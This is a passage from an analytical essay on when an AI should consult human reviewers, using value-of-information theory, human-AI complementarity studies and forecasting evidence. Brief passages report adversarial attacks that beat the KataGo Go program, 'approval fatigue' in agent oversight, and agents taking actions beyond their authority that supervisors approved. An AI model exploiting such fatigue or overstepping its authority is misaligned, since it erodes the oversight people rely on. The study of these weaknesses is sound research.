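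Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and answers. Smoothness then has to hold for the distribution of answers as a whole, not just for each set of answers separately. The condition on the agent's policy mixes facts about the agent with facts about its information, and their main refinement is to replace it with a separate requirement on each. The agent's utility must give it a single best act for any credences it might hold, and its credences after each possible answer must approach their starting point as θ goes to zero.

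They show by example that the result can fail without these requirements. An agent that is indifferent between two acts benefits from the slightest hint, because the hint breaks the tie. In one of their examples, one possible answer is rare but reveals the true state with certainty. As θ shrinks, that answer becomes rarer but stays conclusive, so the first small amount of information has positive value.

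In the running example, *p* can serve as θ. As *p* falls towards zero, a warning raises the AI's credence in a flaw by less and less, to 4.1% when *p* is 10% and to 2.2% when *p* is 1%. The AI goes ahead in every case, so a small increase in *p* from zero is worth nothing. If *r* were zero, a reviewer without insight would never report a flaw. Any warning would then prove that the plan was flawed, however small *p* was, and the answer would be worth 2*p*. This is Chade and Schlee's rare but conclusive answer. A small credence in the reviewer is therefore worthless only because the reviewer might raise a false alarm.

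Information has no natural unit, but Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units doesn't remove the problem. If the first small amount of information has zero marginal value and a positive marginal cost, the agent's preferences still dip however one rescales θ, and it still won't buy just a little.

The assumed relation between effort and evidence matters more. Suppose a firm observes an unknown quantity plus random noise. The theorem applies if the strength of the signal grows in proportion to θ. It does not apply if the strength grows with the square root of θ, as when θ counts independent observations, because even a small θ is then quite informative. Chade and Schlee conclude that their sufficient conditions are strong, but that increasing returns to information are hard to rule out in any very general model.

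De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition that depends only on the information. They take the average distance that an answer moves the agent's credences and divide it by θ. If this ratio goes to zero with θ, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the agent's preferences. The condition is tight because, under general assumptions, some agent would value even that first amount if the ratio did not go to zero.

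The reviewer in the running example does not meet this condition. Her answer moves the AI's credence in a flaw by an average of 2*pq*(1 − *q*), or 0.039*p*, which is proportional to *p*. So some agent should value her answer at even the smallest *p*. The AI facing a loss of 490 is one, because it is exactly undecided and any warning with some insight behind it is enough to stop it from going ahead. The AI facing a loss of 100 gets no value from the same answer because going ahead is clearly better at the outset.

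De Lara and Gossner (2019) make this difference precise in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define an agent's *confidence set* as all the credences at which every act that is now best would still be best. Information has positive value if and only if it might move the agent's credences outside this set. For the AI with its original pay-offs, the set contains every credence in a flaw from 0 to 9.1%.

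They illustrate the possibilities with a person deciding how much insurance to buy, who can learn that the probability of a loss is slightly higher or lower than she thought. If she is clearly better off uninsured, slightly bad news won't make her buy a policy, and the information is worth nothing. If she is exactly undecided, its value is proportional to the size of the change in probability. If she has already bought a policy and can adjust her cover, its value is proportional to the square of that change, because she makes only a small adjustment and her old level of cover was nearly right.

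### Advice the AI can check

Now suppose the reviewer says where the flaw is, and the AI can check whether she is right. Assume for now that checking takes no time or effort. If she has insight, the AI confirms the flaw and holds off. If she has none, the AI finds that what she pointed to is not a flaw, so it knows her report was noise, returns to its 2% credence in a flaw and goes ahead.

When the AI can check the reviewer's answer, false alarms no longer cause any loss. The AI gains *L* whenever she has insight and the plan is flawed, so her answer has an expected value of *pqL*, or 2*p* in the example. This is positive for every *p* above zero. With a query cost *c* of 0.01, the AI should ask whenever *p* exceeds 0.5%. If it had to take her answer on trust, the same query cost would raise the break-even credence only from 28.1% to 28.4%.

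| Credence in her insight, *p* | Credence in a flaw after an unchecked warning | Value of her answer on trust | Value if the AI can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 4.1% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 9.7% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 18.3% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 65% | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Checking an answer helps most when the AI has little confidence in the reviewer. It adds nothing at *p* = 100%, because there are no false alarms to catch, but at *p* = 1% the answer has no value unless the AI checks it.

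The check doesn't have to be perfect. If one false report in a hundred passes it, using the check is like taking the advice of a reviewer whose false-alarm rate is 0.001 instead of 0.1. The break-even odds also fall by a factor of 100, to 0.0039, and with a query cost of 0.01 the AI should ask if *p* exceeds about 0.9%. A check can also miss real flaws. If it rejects all false reports but confirms only half of the real flaws, and the AI disregards the rest, the answer is worth half as much.

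Being able to check a reported flaw helps only if the AI would otherwise have gone ahead. At *L* = 1,000 it holds off by default, so confirming a flaw changes nothing. Only a clean report can change its choice, and the AI still has to take that on trust, so the break-even credence is 48% whether or not it can check a reported flaw. In this case the AI needs evidence in the plan's favour that it can check, such as a proof that the plan is safe.

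### The cost of checking

Checking takes time and computing power. Write *v* for the cost of checking one report. The reviewer reports a flaw with probability *pq* + *r*(1 − *p*), so an AI that plans to check every report should ask when

*pqL* > *c* + *v*[*pq* + *r*(1 − *p*)]

When *p* is small, almost all the checks are on false alarms. With *p* = 1% and 10,000 plans, the reviewer reports 2 real flaws and raises 990 false alarms, so the AI makes 992 checks to avoid losses of 200. Asking 10,000 times at 0.01 each costs 100, which leaves 100 for the checks. Consulting the reviewer therefore loses money if each check costs more than about 0.1.

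With *c* = 0.01, the break-even credence is 0.75% if a check costs 0.05, 5.3% if it costs 1, and 21% if it costs 5. Above a cost of about 7.2, checking no longer lowers the break-even credence, and the AI does better to ask only reviewers it is willing to trust.

The false-alarm rate also matters much less when advice is easy to check. If the AI has to take her word, a reviewer who reports a flaw in every plan, even when she has no insight, is nearly useless until *p* reaches about 80%. If the AI can check her report, and checking lowers the payoff by 0.05, it should consult her whenever *p* exceeds 2.9%.

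*Does AI Help or Harm? (2026)* analyses decisions with the same two stages, but with an AI giving the advice. The decision-maker receives the advice, then chooses how much further information to buy. The value of the advice therefore depends on the best next step, which may be to investigate. Likewise, an AI that has heard a warning can go ahead, hold off or check.

Checking a warning helps an AI whether or not it trusts its reviewer, but for different reasons. At *p* = 10% the AI would ignore an unchecked warning, so checking helps by sometimes stopping a flawed plan. At *p* = 50% the AI would hold off after an unchecked warning, so checking helps only by restoring plans it would otherwise have abandoned. Five out of six warnings come from a reviewer without insight, and in each of those cases a check restores a plan worth 7.8, so the check is worth 6.5 to the AI.

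### Rare proofs and faint hints

The same amount of information can be useful or useless depending on how it arrives, so the small amount that a reviewer with *p* = 1% provides does not by itself explain why she is worth so little on trust. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, makes this precise by measuring information by how far answers move an agent's credences on average. The measure must give more than proportionate weight to large movements, as the average squared movement does.

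Two sources can score the same on that measure but differ in value. One is the reviewer with *p* = 1% whose reports the AI can check for free. She has a 0.02% chance of raising the AI's credence in a flaw from 2% to certainty, and otherwise barely moves it. The other source always gives a faint hint, which is equally likely to raise the credence to 3.4% or lower it to 0.6%. The average squared movement is about 0.00019 for both. The reviewer is worth 0.02 to the AI, but the hints are worth nothing, because the AI goes ahead whether its credence is 3.4% or 0.6%.

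Whitmeyer considers the best and worst forms that a given amount of information could take. The *efficient value of information* is the worth of that amount in the form most useful for the agent's decision. He proves that this value never has increasing returns and that, if the agent has a real choice to make, even the first small amount has positive marginal value. In the proof, an agent allowed the average of two amounts can use a lottery between the best source of each amount, so it does at least as well as the average of their values.

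The *inefficient value of information* is the value of a given amount of information in its least useful form. If the agent has finitely many acts worth considering, this value is zero for small amounts at almost every starting credence, and the only exceptions are credences on the boundary between acts. In the running example, hints can carry as much information as a checkable reviewer with *p* = 7% and still be worthless, as long as they always leave the AI's credence in a flaw below 9.1%.

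A warning that falls short of proof can be worth more than conclusive proof for the same amount of information. If that amount is 0.00019 by the squared measure, the most valuable advice is a warning that comes in about 0.9% of cases and raises the AI's credence to about 16%. It is worth 0.074, more than three times as much as the rare proof. An answer is valuable only if it moves the AI past the point at which it would change its mind, and certainty takes more information than that. The advantage of checkable advice is that even a person whom the AI hardly trusts can give it a proof, whereas her unsupported word could not raise its credence to 16%.

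De Lara and Gossner find the same contrast between two ways of watching for evidence over a short time. In one, the agent observes a continuous, noisy signal whose drift depends on the truth. In the other, it waits for a discrete event that is more frequent if a hypothesis is true. When the agent clearly prefers one act, the first moment of watching the noisy signal has zero marginal value, while the first moment of waiting for the event has positive marginal value if seeing the event would change the agent's choice, and zero otherwise.

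Whitmeyer's result does not imply that agents will buy information in small quantities. In an example from *Contracting for Information (2026)*, the cost of information depends on how much it reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. At almost any price, the agent's best purchase is either no information or at least a fixed minimum amount. This can happen without increasing returns because, as Whitmeyer notes, the efficient value can rise in a straight line over some range. An agent facing a constant price over that range wants either none of the information in it or all of it.

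### Which insights an AI can check

Logical insights are often checkable because confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone may struggle to find two factors of 8,051 but needs only one multiplication to confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a reviewer might notice that step four of an AI's plan makes step nine impossible. The AI may have missed this conflict among thousands of pairs of steps, but it can check one pair quickly. Proofs, counterexamples, arithmetical errors and inputs that crash a program are also often easier to check than to find.

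Other logical insights come without anything to examine. An experienced engineer may judge that a design is too complicated to work, and be right, without being able to name the part that will fail. The verdict that a plan is sound is also hard to check, even when it is correct. A reviewer can show that a plan is flawed by pointing to one flaw, but to show that it has none she needs a proof or an exhaustive search. (An AI whose own reasoning is defective may also fail to recognise a correct objection when it sees one, which is a separate problem.)

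An AI can check a perceptual insight if it can get to the evidence once it knows where to look. If a reviewer reports that a road is closed, the AI may confirm this from a traffic feed or a photograph. In that case it could have found the evidence itself, and her contribution was to direct its attention. If she reports how a patient looked yesterday, the AI can no longer check and has only her word. Much of what people perceive and machines do not is like this, including tone of voice, a smell in a workshop or a remark in a corridor.

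Many perceptual reports can be partly checked. A photograph or a second witness can filter out some false alarms, even though the photograph may be old and the second witness may have heard the story from the first. Even a check that removes nine in ten false reports lowers the break-even odds from 0.39 to 0.039, and the break-even credence from 28% to 3.8%.

How the AI asks can affect which kind of advice it gets. Suppose *p* is 10%, and that in half of the cases where the reviewer has insight, she could show the AI what she sees. If the AI asks only whether the plan is flawed, her answer has no value to it. If it asks which step fails and why, and can check her reply without any effort, it gains 0.1 on average from the flaws she can show.

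However, an AI should not always disregard a warning that comes without reasons. Taking advice on trust from a reviewer with *p* = 50% is still worth 0.61, even if she can never explain herself, and an AI that accepted only proofs would lose all of that value.

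## How large the credence in human insight should be

With the original pay-offs, an answer that the AI must take on trust has value only if *p*, the AI's credence in the reviewer's insight, is above about 28%. To estimate *p*, the AI needs records of what it concluded, what the person concluded and what turned out to be true. A mathematical proof can show that people sometimes see what a given system cannot, but it can't show how often they do.

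### A program that an accurate system cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that either answer a question or abstain. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, and *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. A *human-level reasoning system* has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

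The simplest version of the proof concerns the task of judging whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. Let A be an AI system that performs this task, always responds in a finite time and always gives the same response to the same question. Now write a program, G, that works as follows:

1. G runs A on G's own code and obtains A's verdict on whether G always finishes.
2. If the verdict is "always finishes", G enters an endless loop.
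3. If A gives any other response, including "don't know", G stops at once.

If A answered "always finishes", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G always reaches step 3 and stops. A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G always finishes, although A can never output this answer.

The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes run forever. G now takes two inputs, a program and a *trace*, which is a step-by-step record of A evaluating that program. If the trace is genuine and ends in "always finishes", G runs the program on the same two inputs and returns "Not" followed by the program's output. Otherwise G returns 0. If A is accurate, G finishes on every input. But if a genuine trace of A evaluating G ended in "always finishes", then G, given its own code and that trace, would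 have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. No such trace exists, so even a randomized A has no chance of giving the right answer about G.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for searching a network. One result is that, for any number of steps T, some program has a short proof that it does not finish within T steps, but an accurate and trusted system cannot say so unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. A system that always responds, and whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, must still abstain on some program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

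### Where the human advantage comes from

The person's proof that G finishes assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the proof shows only that G finishes if A is accurate, and A may be able to work that out too. If A is inaccurate, it might answer "always finishes", and G would then loop forever. A second AI system that made the same assumption as the person could give the same proof.

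Consulting a person can help A with this problem. Once A has the person's proof, A and the proof together form a new system, which can judge G correctly because G runs only the old A. Panigrahy and Sharan consider such extensions and point out that someone can always write a new version of G for the extended system.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 made a much stronger claim, that humans have mathematical insights no machine can have. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any sufficiently expressive formal system, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable, and argued that humans can see that these statements are true. According to Panigrahy and Sharan, a core objection is that humans cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. To see that a system's unprovable statement is true, a person must know that the system is consistent,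 and nobody knows this about a system that models their own mind.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection because their theorem assumes that A is accurate and doesn't require humans to know that they themselves are sound. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

The theorem is little help in estimating *p*. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case, and grant that a system subject to them could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The program G is built to defeat one particular system, while an ordinary delivery plan or medical diagnosis doesn't contain a copy of the system judging it. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such self-reference may become plausible as systems become general-purpose. An AI might, for example, have to assess a plan that depends on its own later assessments. But the theorem would hold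 whether people saw something the AI missed in one plan in a million or one in two, and only the second rate is above the 28% threshold.

### Measuring what a person adds

Estimating *p* by comparing the accuracy of the AI and the reviewer can give the wrong answer. In the running example, an AI that judges every plan sound is right 98% of the time. The careful reviewer is right only 90% of the time, yet her advice is worth 0.82 to the AI. Advice from a reviewer who calls every plan sound is worth nothing to the AI, even though that reviewer is also right 98% of the time.

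What matters is whether the person's judgment improves decisions that already make full use of the AI's. Guo and colleagues measure this as *complementary information*. If A stands for the AI's judgments and H for the human's, the value of what the human adds is

R(A, H) − R(A)

where R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the judgments in brackets and makes the best possible use of them. Subtracting R(H) instead of R(A) gives the value of what the AI adds to the human.

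To estimate the difference from data:

1. Collect past cases for which the AI's judgment, the human's judgment and the truth are all known.
2. Fit one statistical model that predicts the truth from the AI's judgment alone, and another that predicts it from both judgments.
3. For each case, find the best act according to each model and record the payoff that act would have brought.
4. Average the difference between the two payoffs.

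Guo and colleagues advise cross-validation, which means testing the models on cases not used to fit them. Otherwise, a model with more inputs can look better just because it has fitted the noise.

A person's advice may be worth far more, or far less, when combined with the AI's judgment than on its own. Guo and colleagues give an example with two random bits, each 0 or 1, where the task is to say whether they differ. Knowing only one bit doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for an AI that advises a human. It proves that the ratio between what a signal adds and what it is worth alone can be any number from zero upwards.

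If a reviewer answers only "flawed" or "sound", the AI can calculate *p* by subtracting the share of sound plans she flags from the share of flawed plans she flags. This works because, in the running example's model, she flags a flawed plan with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* and a sound one with probability (1 − *p*)*r*, so the difference is *p*. For the careful reviewer, *p* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for the over-cautious one it is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65.

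The AI should count only plans it had judged sound, because a reviewer adds nothing by catching flaws the AI has already caught. Few of those plans will be flawed, so the estimate is rough. At a 2% flaw rate, 1,000 plans would include only about 20 flawed ones. If the reviewer's true rate of catching them is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

### Experiments with house prices, X-rays and faked videos

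Guo and colleagues tested their measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They built two AI models with nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used all six features that participants saw for each house, including two that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret. The other used only the four undisguised features. By the researchers' measure, the six-feature model could reduce the error in human estimates by 4.6 percentage points, and the four-feature model by 2.0.

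People didn't automatically benefit from the extra information. Across all conditions, their average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the six-feature model and 6.0 with the four-feature model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The six-feature model reduced error clearly more, by 6.9 points against 5.3, only when the display highlighted the features from which the AI drew information that people lacked. The measure gives the most that an ideal user could gain, so an actual user, human or AI, may gain less.

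The house-price experiment measured what an AI adds to people. Guo and colleagues also measured the reverse, using radiologists' reports and five AI models' predictions about heart problems in chest X-rays. On 12,229 test images, the reports added information to every model's predictions, and vice versa. The radiologists' judgments were therefore worth having even for a decision-maker who already had an AI's prediction.

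The same researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions alone captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's judgments alone captured about 15%. People still seemed to make more use than the AI did of whether the video showed a person with dark skin. When people saw the AI's predictions, their share rose only to about 30%, well below the AI's share.

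### When errors overlap

A reviewer helps most when her errors differ from the AI's. If they both rely on the same mistaken news report, her agreement should not make the AI more confident. Treating such opinions as independent is a mistake that Amin and colleagues call *correlation neglect*. They show that it can cause advice from an informative AI to make a person's decisions worse. An AI could make the same mistake with human advice by counting shared evidence twice.

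*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a decision-maker can be sure of benefiting from an adviser of uncertain quality. In the paper's model the human decides and the AI advises, but the same mathematics applies when the roles are swapped. If the decision-maker knows exactly how the adviser's signals relate to the truth, any signal that isn't redundant helps. If that relationship is uncertain, the decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the adviser's signal has at least some minimum positive relationship to the truth.

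If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

γ < δ × (the share of noise in the decision-maker's own signal)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the decision-maker considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the adviser's signal and the truth. The share of noise is the fraction of the variance in the decision-maker's own signal that comes from error. For example, if a tenth of the variance in an AI's signal is noise, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. A more accurate AI therefore needs advisers whose errors covary less with its own. This version of the result assumes that errors are normally distributed and predictions are scored by squared error.

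Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. People may still have something to add, but an AI that is unsure how good their judgment is has less assurance that their advice will help.

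Research on combining forecasts supports the emphasis on different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts, and that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to combined forecasts because its predictions were less like the others'. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger but redundant one. People could improve an AI's forecasts in this way even if they are weaker forecasters, but only if their errors differ from the AI's.

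### Evidence from games, forecasting and medicine

Board games offer the clearest examples of strong programs missing something that people can see. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo misjudged as safe until the attacker captured it. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Panigrahy and Sharan note that many advanced chess engines still struggle with certain positions that are relatively easy for human experts.

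These cases show that a system can be far better than people overall and still have blind spots that people can understand. But a computer search found KataGo's weakness, so that case is better evidence that people can recognize and exploit such a flaw than that they would have discovered it. The opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo was also targeting the flaw, so its win rate doesn't measure how often the flaw matters in ordinary play.

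Forecasting gives a more representative sample of questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the humans' forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 per question against the humans, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the humans' favour, again not statistically significant.

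The teams had similar accuracy, but that does not show how much either could add to the other. In spring the humans did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Their forecasts differed, so a combination might have beaten both teams, or it might have gained almost nothing, because some differences between forecasts are just noise. A combined team of humans and bots would have been a more direct test, but Metaculus did not report one for that tournament.

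Other researchers have combined human and AI judgments, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models. It also cites a 2024 finding by Schoenegger and colleagues that language models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate when the models saw the median human forecast. That finding is direct evidence of people improving an AI's judgments, though the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

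By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in forecasting the success of new ventures. Combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's, through simple methods such as averaging and voting, gave worse results than using the model alone. An ideal decision-maker would have done at least as well as the model alone, because it could have given the human's forecast little or no weight. The result shows that averaging in a weaker judge can do harm, but the human may still have had information to add.

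In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Better than Doctors*, relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases.

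These figures are strong evidence that the system is more accurate than generalists on cases of this kind, but they don't show how much the physicians' diagnoses would add to the system's. Even if both percentages for the hard cases refer to the same set, the physicians might have been right only where the system was also right, in which case their diagnoses might add nothing, or they might have been right on all of the 17% that the system missed. A simulated case also gives a physician no chance to notice how a real patient looks or moves, so the study could not detect that kind of perceptual insight. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

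To settle this question, researchers would need to report how often humans are right when the AI is wrong, and how often the reverse happens. On the safety-related items in Shi and colleagues' study where only one of the two was right, the human panel was right 45% of the time. An AI with that record should take a panel's disagreement seriously, although it would be right slightly more often by keeping its own answer than by adopting the panel's.

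### Trial queries

General studies like these can give an AI only a rough starting value for *p*. The AI can learn more about a particular reviewer by asking her questions and later checking her answers against the truth. These *trial queries* can be useful even when no single answer has any value on its own.

Suppose the AI will make many plans like the one in the running example, and a new reviewer is available. The AI has 10% credence that she is an expert with insight into every plan, and 90% credence that she has insight into none and flags a tenth of plans at random. Her next answer therefore has a 10% chance of coming from insight, which is below the break-even credence, so that answer has no immediate value.

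The AI asks her about up to 20 plans anyway. It goes ahead with each plan whatever she says, as it would have without her, and then sees whether the plan was flawed. A single mistake shows that she is not an expert, so the AI stops asking. If she gets all 20 right, the AI starts to heed her warnings.

An expert is certain to pass this trial. A reviewer without insight gets each plan right with probability 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 88.4%, because most plans are sound and she usually says so. Her chance of getting 20 right in a row is 0.884²⁰, or about 8.5%. If the reviewer passes, the AI's credence that she is an expert becomes

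0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.085) ≈ 57%

This is well above 28%, so her answers now have value. Before the trial, the AI can calculate its expected gain on each later plan. She has a 10% chance of being an expert, whose advice is worth 2 per plan, and a 7.6% chance of having no insight but passing by luck, in which case the AI would lose 0.78 per plan to false alarms by heeding her. The expected gain is 0.20 − 0.06, or 0.14 per plan.

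Now let the query cost *c* be 0.1. The AI asks about later plans only if the reviewer passes the trial, which happens about 18% of the time, so the expected gain falls to about 0.12 per plan. A reviewer without insight usually makes a mistake early, so the trial takes only about nine questions on average, for a total query cost of about 0.9.

| Plans remaining after the trial | Expected gain on those plans | Cost of the trial | Net gain |
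|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 12.27 | 0.91 | 11.36 |

The trial isn't worth running if only one plan is left, but it clearly is if 100 are left. An AI that considered only the value of the next answer would never ask this reviewer, and so would never find out whether she was an expert.

The AI can learn faster whether a reviewer is an expert by asking her about old plans that it judged sound but that later proved flawed. When she correctly calls a sound plan sound, the odds that she is an expert rise by a factor of 1.11, since a reviewer without insight would do the same 90% of the time. When she catches a flaw, the odds rise by a factor of 10. If she catches the flaws in two old plans, the AI's credence that she is an expert rises from 10% to 92%. The AI asks about the second plan only if she catches the first flaw, so the trial lowers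 expected value by about 0.12 on average. A single later plan more than makes up for this.

The reviewer must not know how the old plans turned out. The AI should also include some sound plans, since otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would pass.

Old plans have another advantage. In a trial on new plans, the AI learns whether a plan was flawed because it goes ahead despite any warnings. Once it starts to hold off when warned, it may never learn which warnings were false alarms. Going ahead after a credible warning would show whether the plan was flawed, but would risk a loss of 100. In many settings, the truth is therefore much harder to obtain than opinions. Byun and Wilder make this point about scientists, who can easily collect a language model's predictions for many experiments but must run the experiments to find out how good the predictions are.

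The AI would also need to repeat the trial after a substantial change in itself or its tasks. A reviewer who reliably spots bad routes may have no insight into budgets, and an AI that has improved may no longer make the mistakes she used to catch. The Metaculus bots went from clearly trailing professional forecasters to nearly matching them in about a year, so a record of what those forecasters could add to the 2025 bots would be a poor guide to what they can add to later ones.

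## What asking costs and how to weigh it

The AI has to compare the estimated value of a reviewer's answer with the query cost, *c*. This cost includes fees, delay, the reviewer's attention, any information the query reveals, and any decline in how carefully the reviewer answers later queries. In the running example, the careful reviewer's answer is worth 0.82 to the AI, so the AI should ask her only if *c* is less than 0.82.

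### What makes up the query cost

The easiest costs to measure are the reviewer's pay and the computing power the AI needs to write the question and read the answer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts two demands on a person's attention separately, the interruption and the time she spends answering. If an agent finds the answer itself while its question is still waiting, it can withdraw the question. That saves her the time of answering, but she has already been interrupted.

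The cost of delay depends on how soon the person can reply. Suppose the careful reviewer charges 0.1, her attention is worth 0.2, and each hour of delay costs the AI 0.1. If she replies in an hour, *c* is 0.4 and asking has a net value of 0.42. If she takes six hours, *c* is 0.9 and the AI should go ahead without asking, even though her answer would be just as good.

Asking a question may reveal the AI's plan, which matters if a trading partner would withdraw on hearing of it. The person may also have to reveal something to answer, such as a medical symptom. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn about this second kind of disclosure in *Value of Information* and recommend that agents collect no more personal data than they need.

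Frequent questions can also make people answer less carefully. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability of systems that ask users to confirm each action. Users get used to the prompts and start approving without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

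Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

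To see how this affects the decision to ask, suppose a reviewer correctly judges every plan she reads properly and approves the rest unread. Her chance of reading a plan properly is 80% minus 0.4 percentage points for every plan the AI sends her that day. She never raises a false alarm, so the value of each answer is twice the chance that she read the plan properly.

| Plans sent in a day | Chance she looks properly | Value of each answer | Total value |
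|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 1.20 | 60 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.80 | 80 |
| 150 | 20% | 0.40 | 60 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The answer to the hundredth question is worth 0.80, but asking it lowers the value of each of the other 99 answers by 0.008, which cancels almost all of the gain. An AI that counted only the value of the present answer would keep asking well past that point. The AI should include the harm to its other questions in *c*. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

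### Acts that cannot be undone

Delay is easier to justify when the AI could not undo its action. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made this point in 1974 about decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A developer who builds now cannot restore the land if it turns out to be more valuable wild, whereas waiting a year leaves both choices open. Someone who ignores the chance of learning more will therefore build too readily. Waiting has extra value, which economists call *option value*, because the decision-maker may learn something and can still act on it.

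Suppose the AI will find out tomorrow whether its plan is sound, whatever it does today. If it cannot undo the plan, going ahead today is worth 7.8, while waiting and then choosing is worth 9.8. The option value of waiting is 2, so the AI should wait if a day's delay loses less than that.

Now suppose the AI can undo a flawed plan tomorrow, so that a flaw means a loss of 5 instead of 100. Going ahead today is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 5, or 9.7, so waiting gains only 0.1. A delay that loses 0.5 is therefore worthwhile only if the plan is irreversible. Asking a reviewer today also gains little if the plan can be undone, because hearing about a flaw one day early no longer prevents much loss.

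Being able to undo an act helps only if the AI learns of the flaw in time. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the opportunity disappears tonight, an AI that waits until tomorrow gets 0, so only an answer that arrives today has any value.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to AI assistants. Their method, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking the user a question before acting and compares it with the value of acting at once and receiving a correction if the result is wrong. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections, than the other methods they compared on this point, all using the same small model.

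### A procedure for asking or acting

Dong and colleagues turn the comparison between *V* and *c* into a procedure for language-model agents that receive vague requests, such as "book a flight to London". The agent works as follows:

1. It assigns probabilities to the different things the user might want.
2. It finds the act with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no.
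4. For each question, it simulates the replies. It estimates how likely each reply is and what its probabilities would become after hearing it.
5. From these figures it calculates each question's net value, *V* − *c*.
6. If the highest net value is positive, it asks that question, updates on the real reply and returns to step 2. Otherwise, or once it has used up its allowance of questions, it acts.

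Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping for a vaguely described product. They compared the procedure with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

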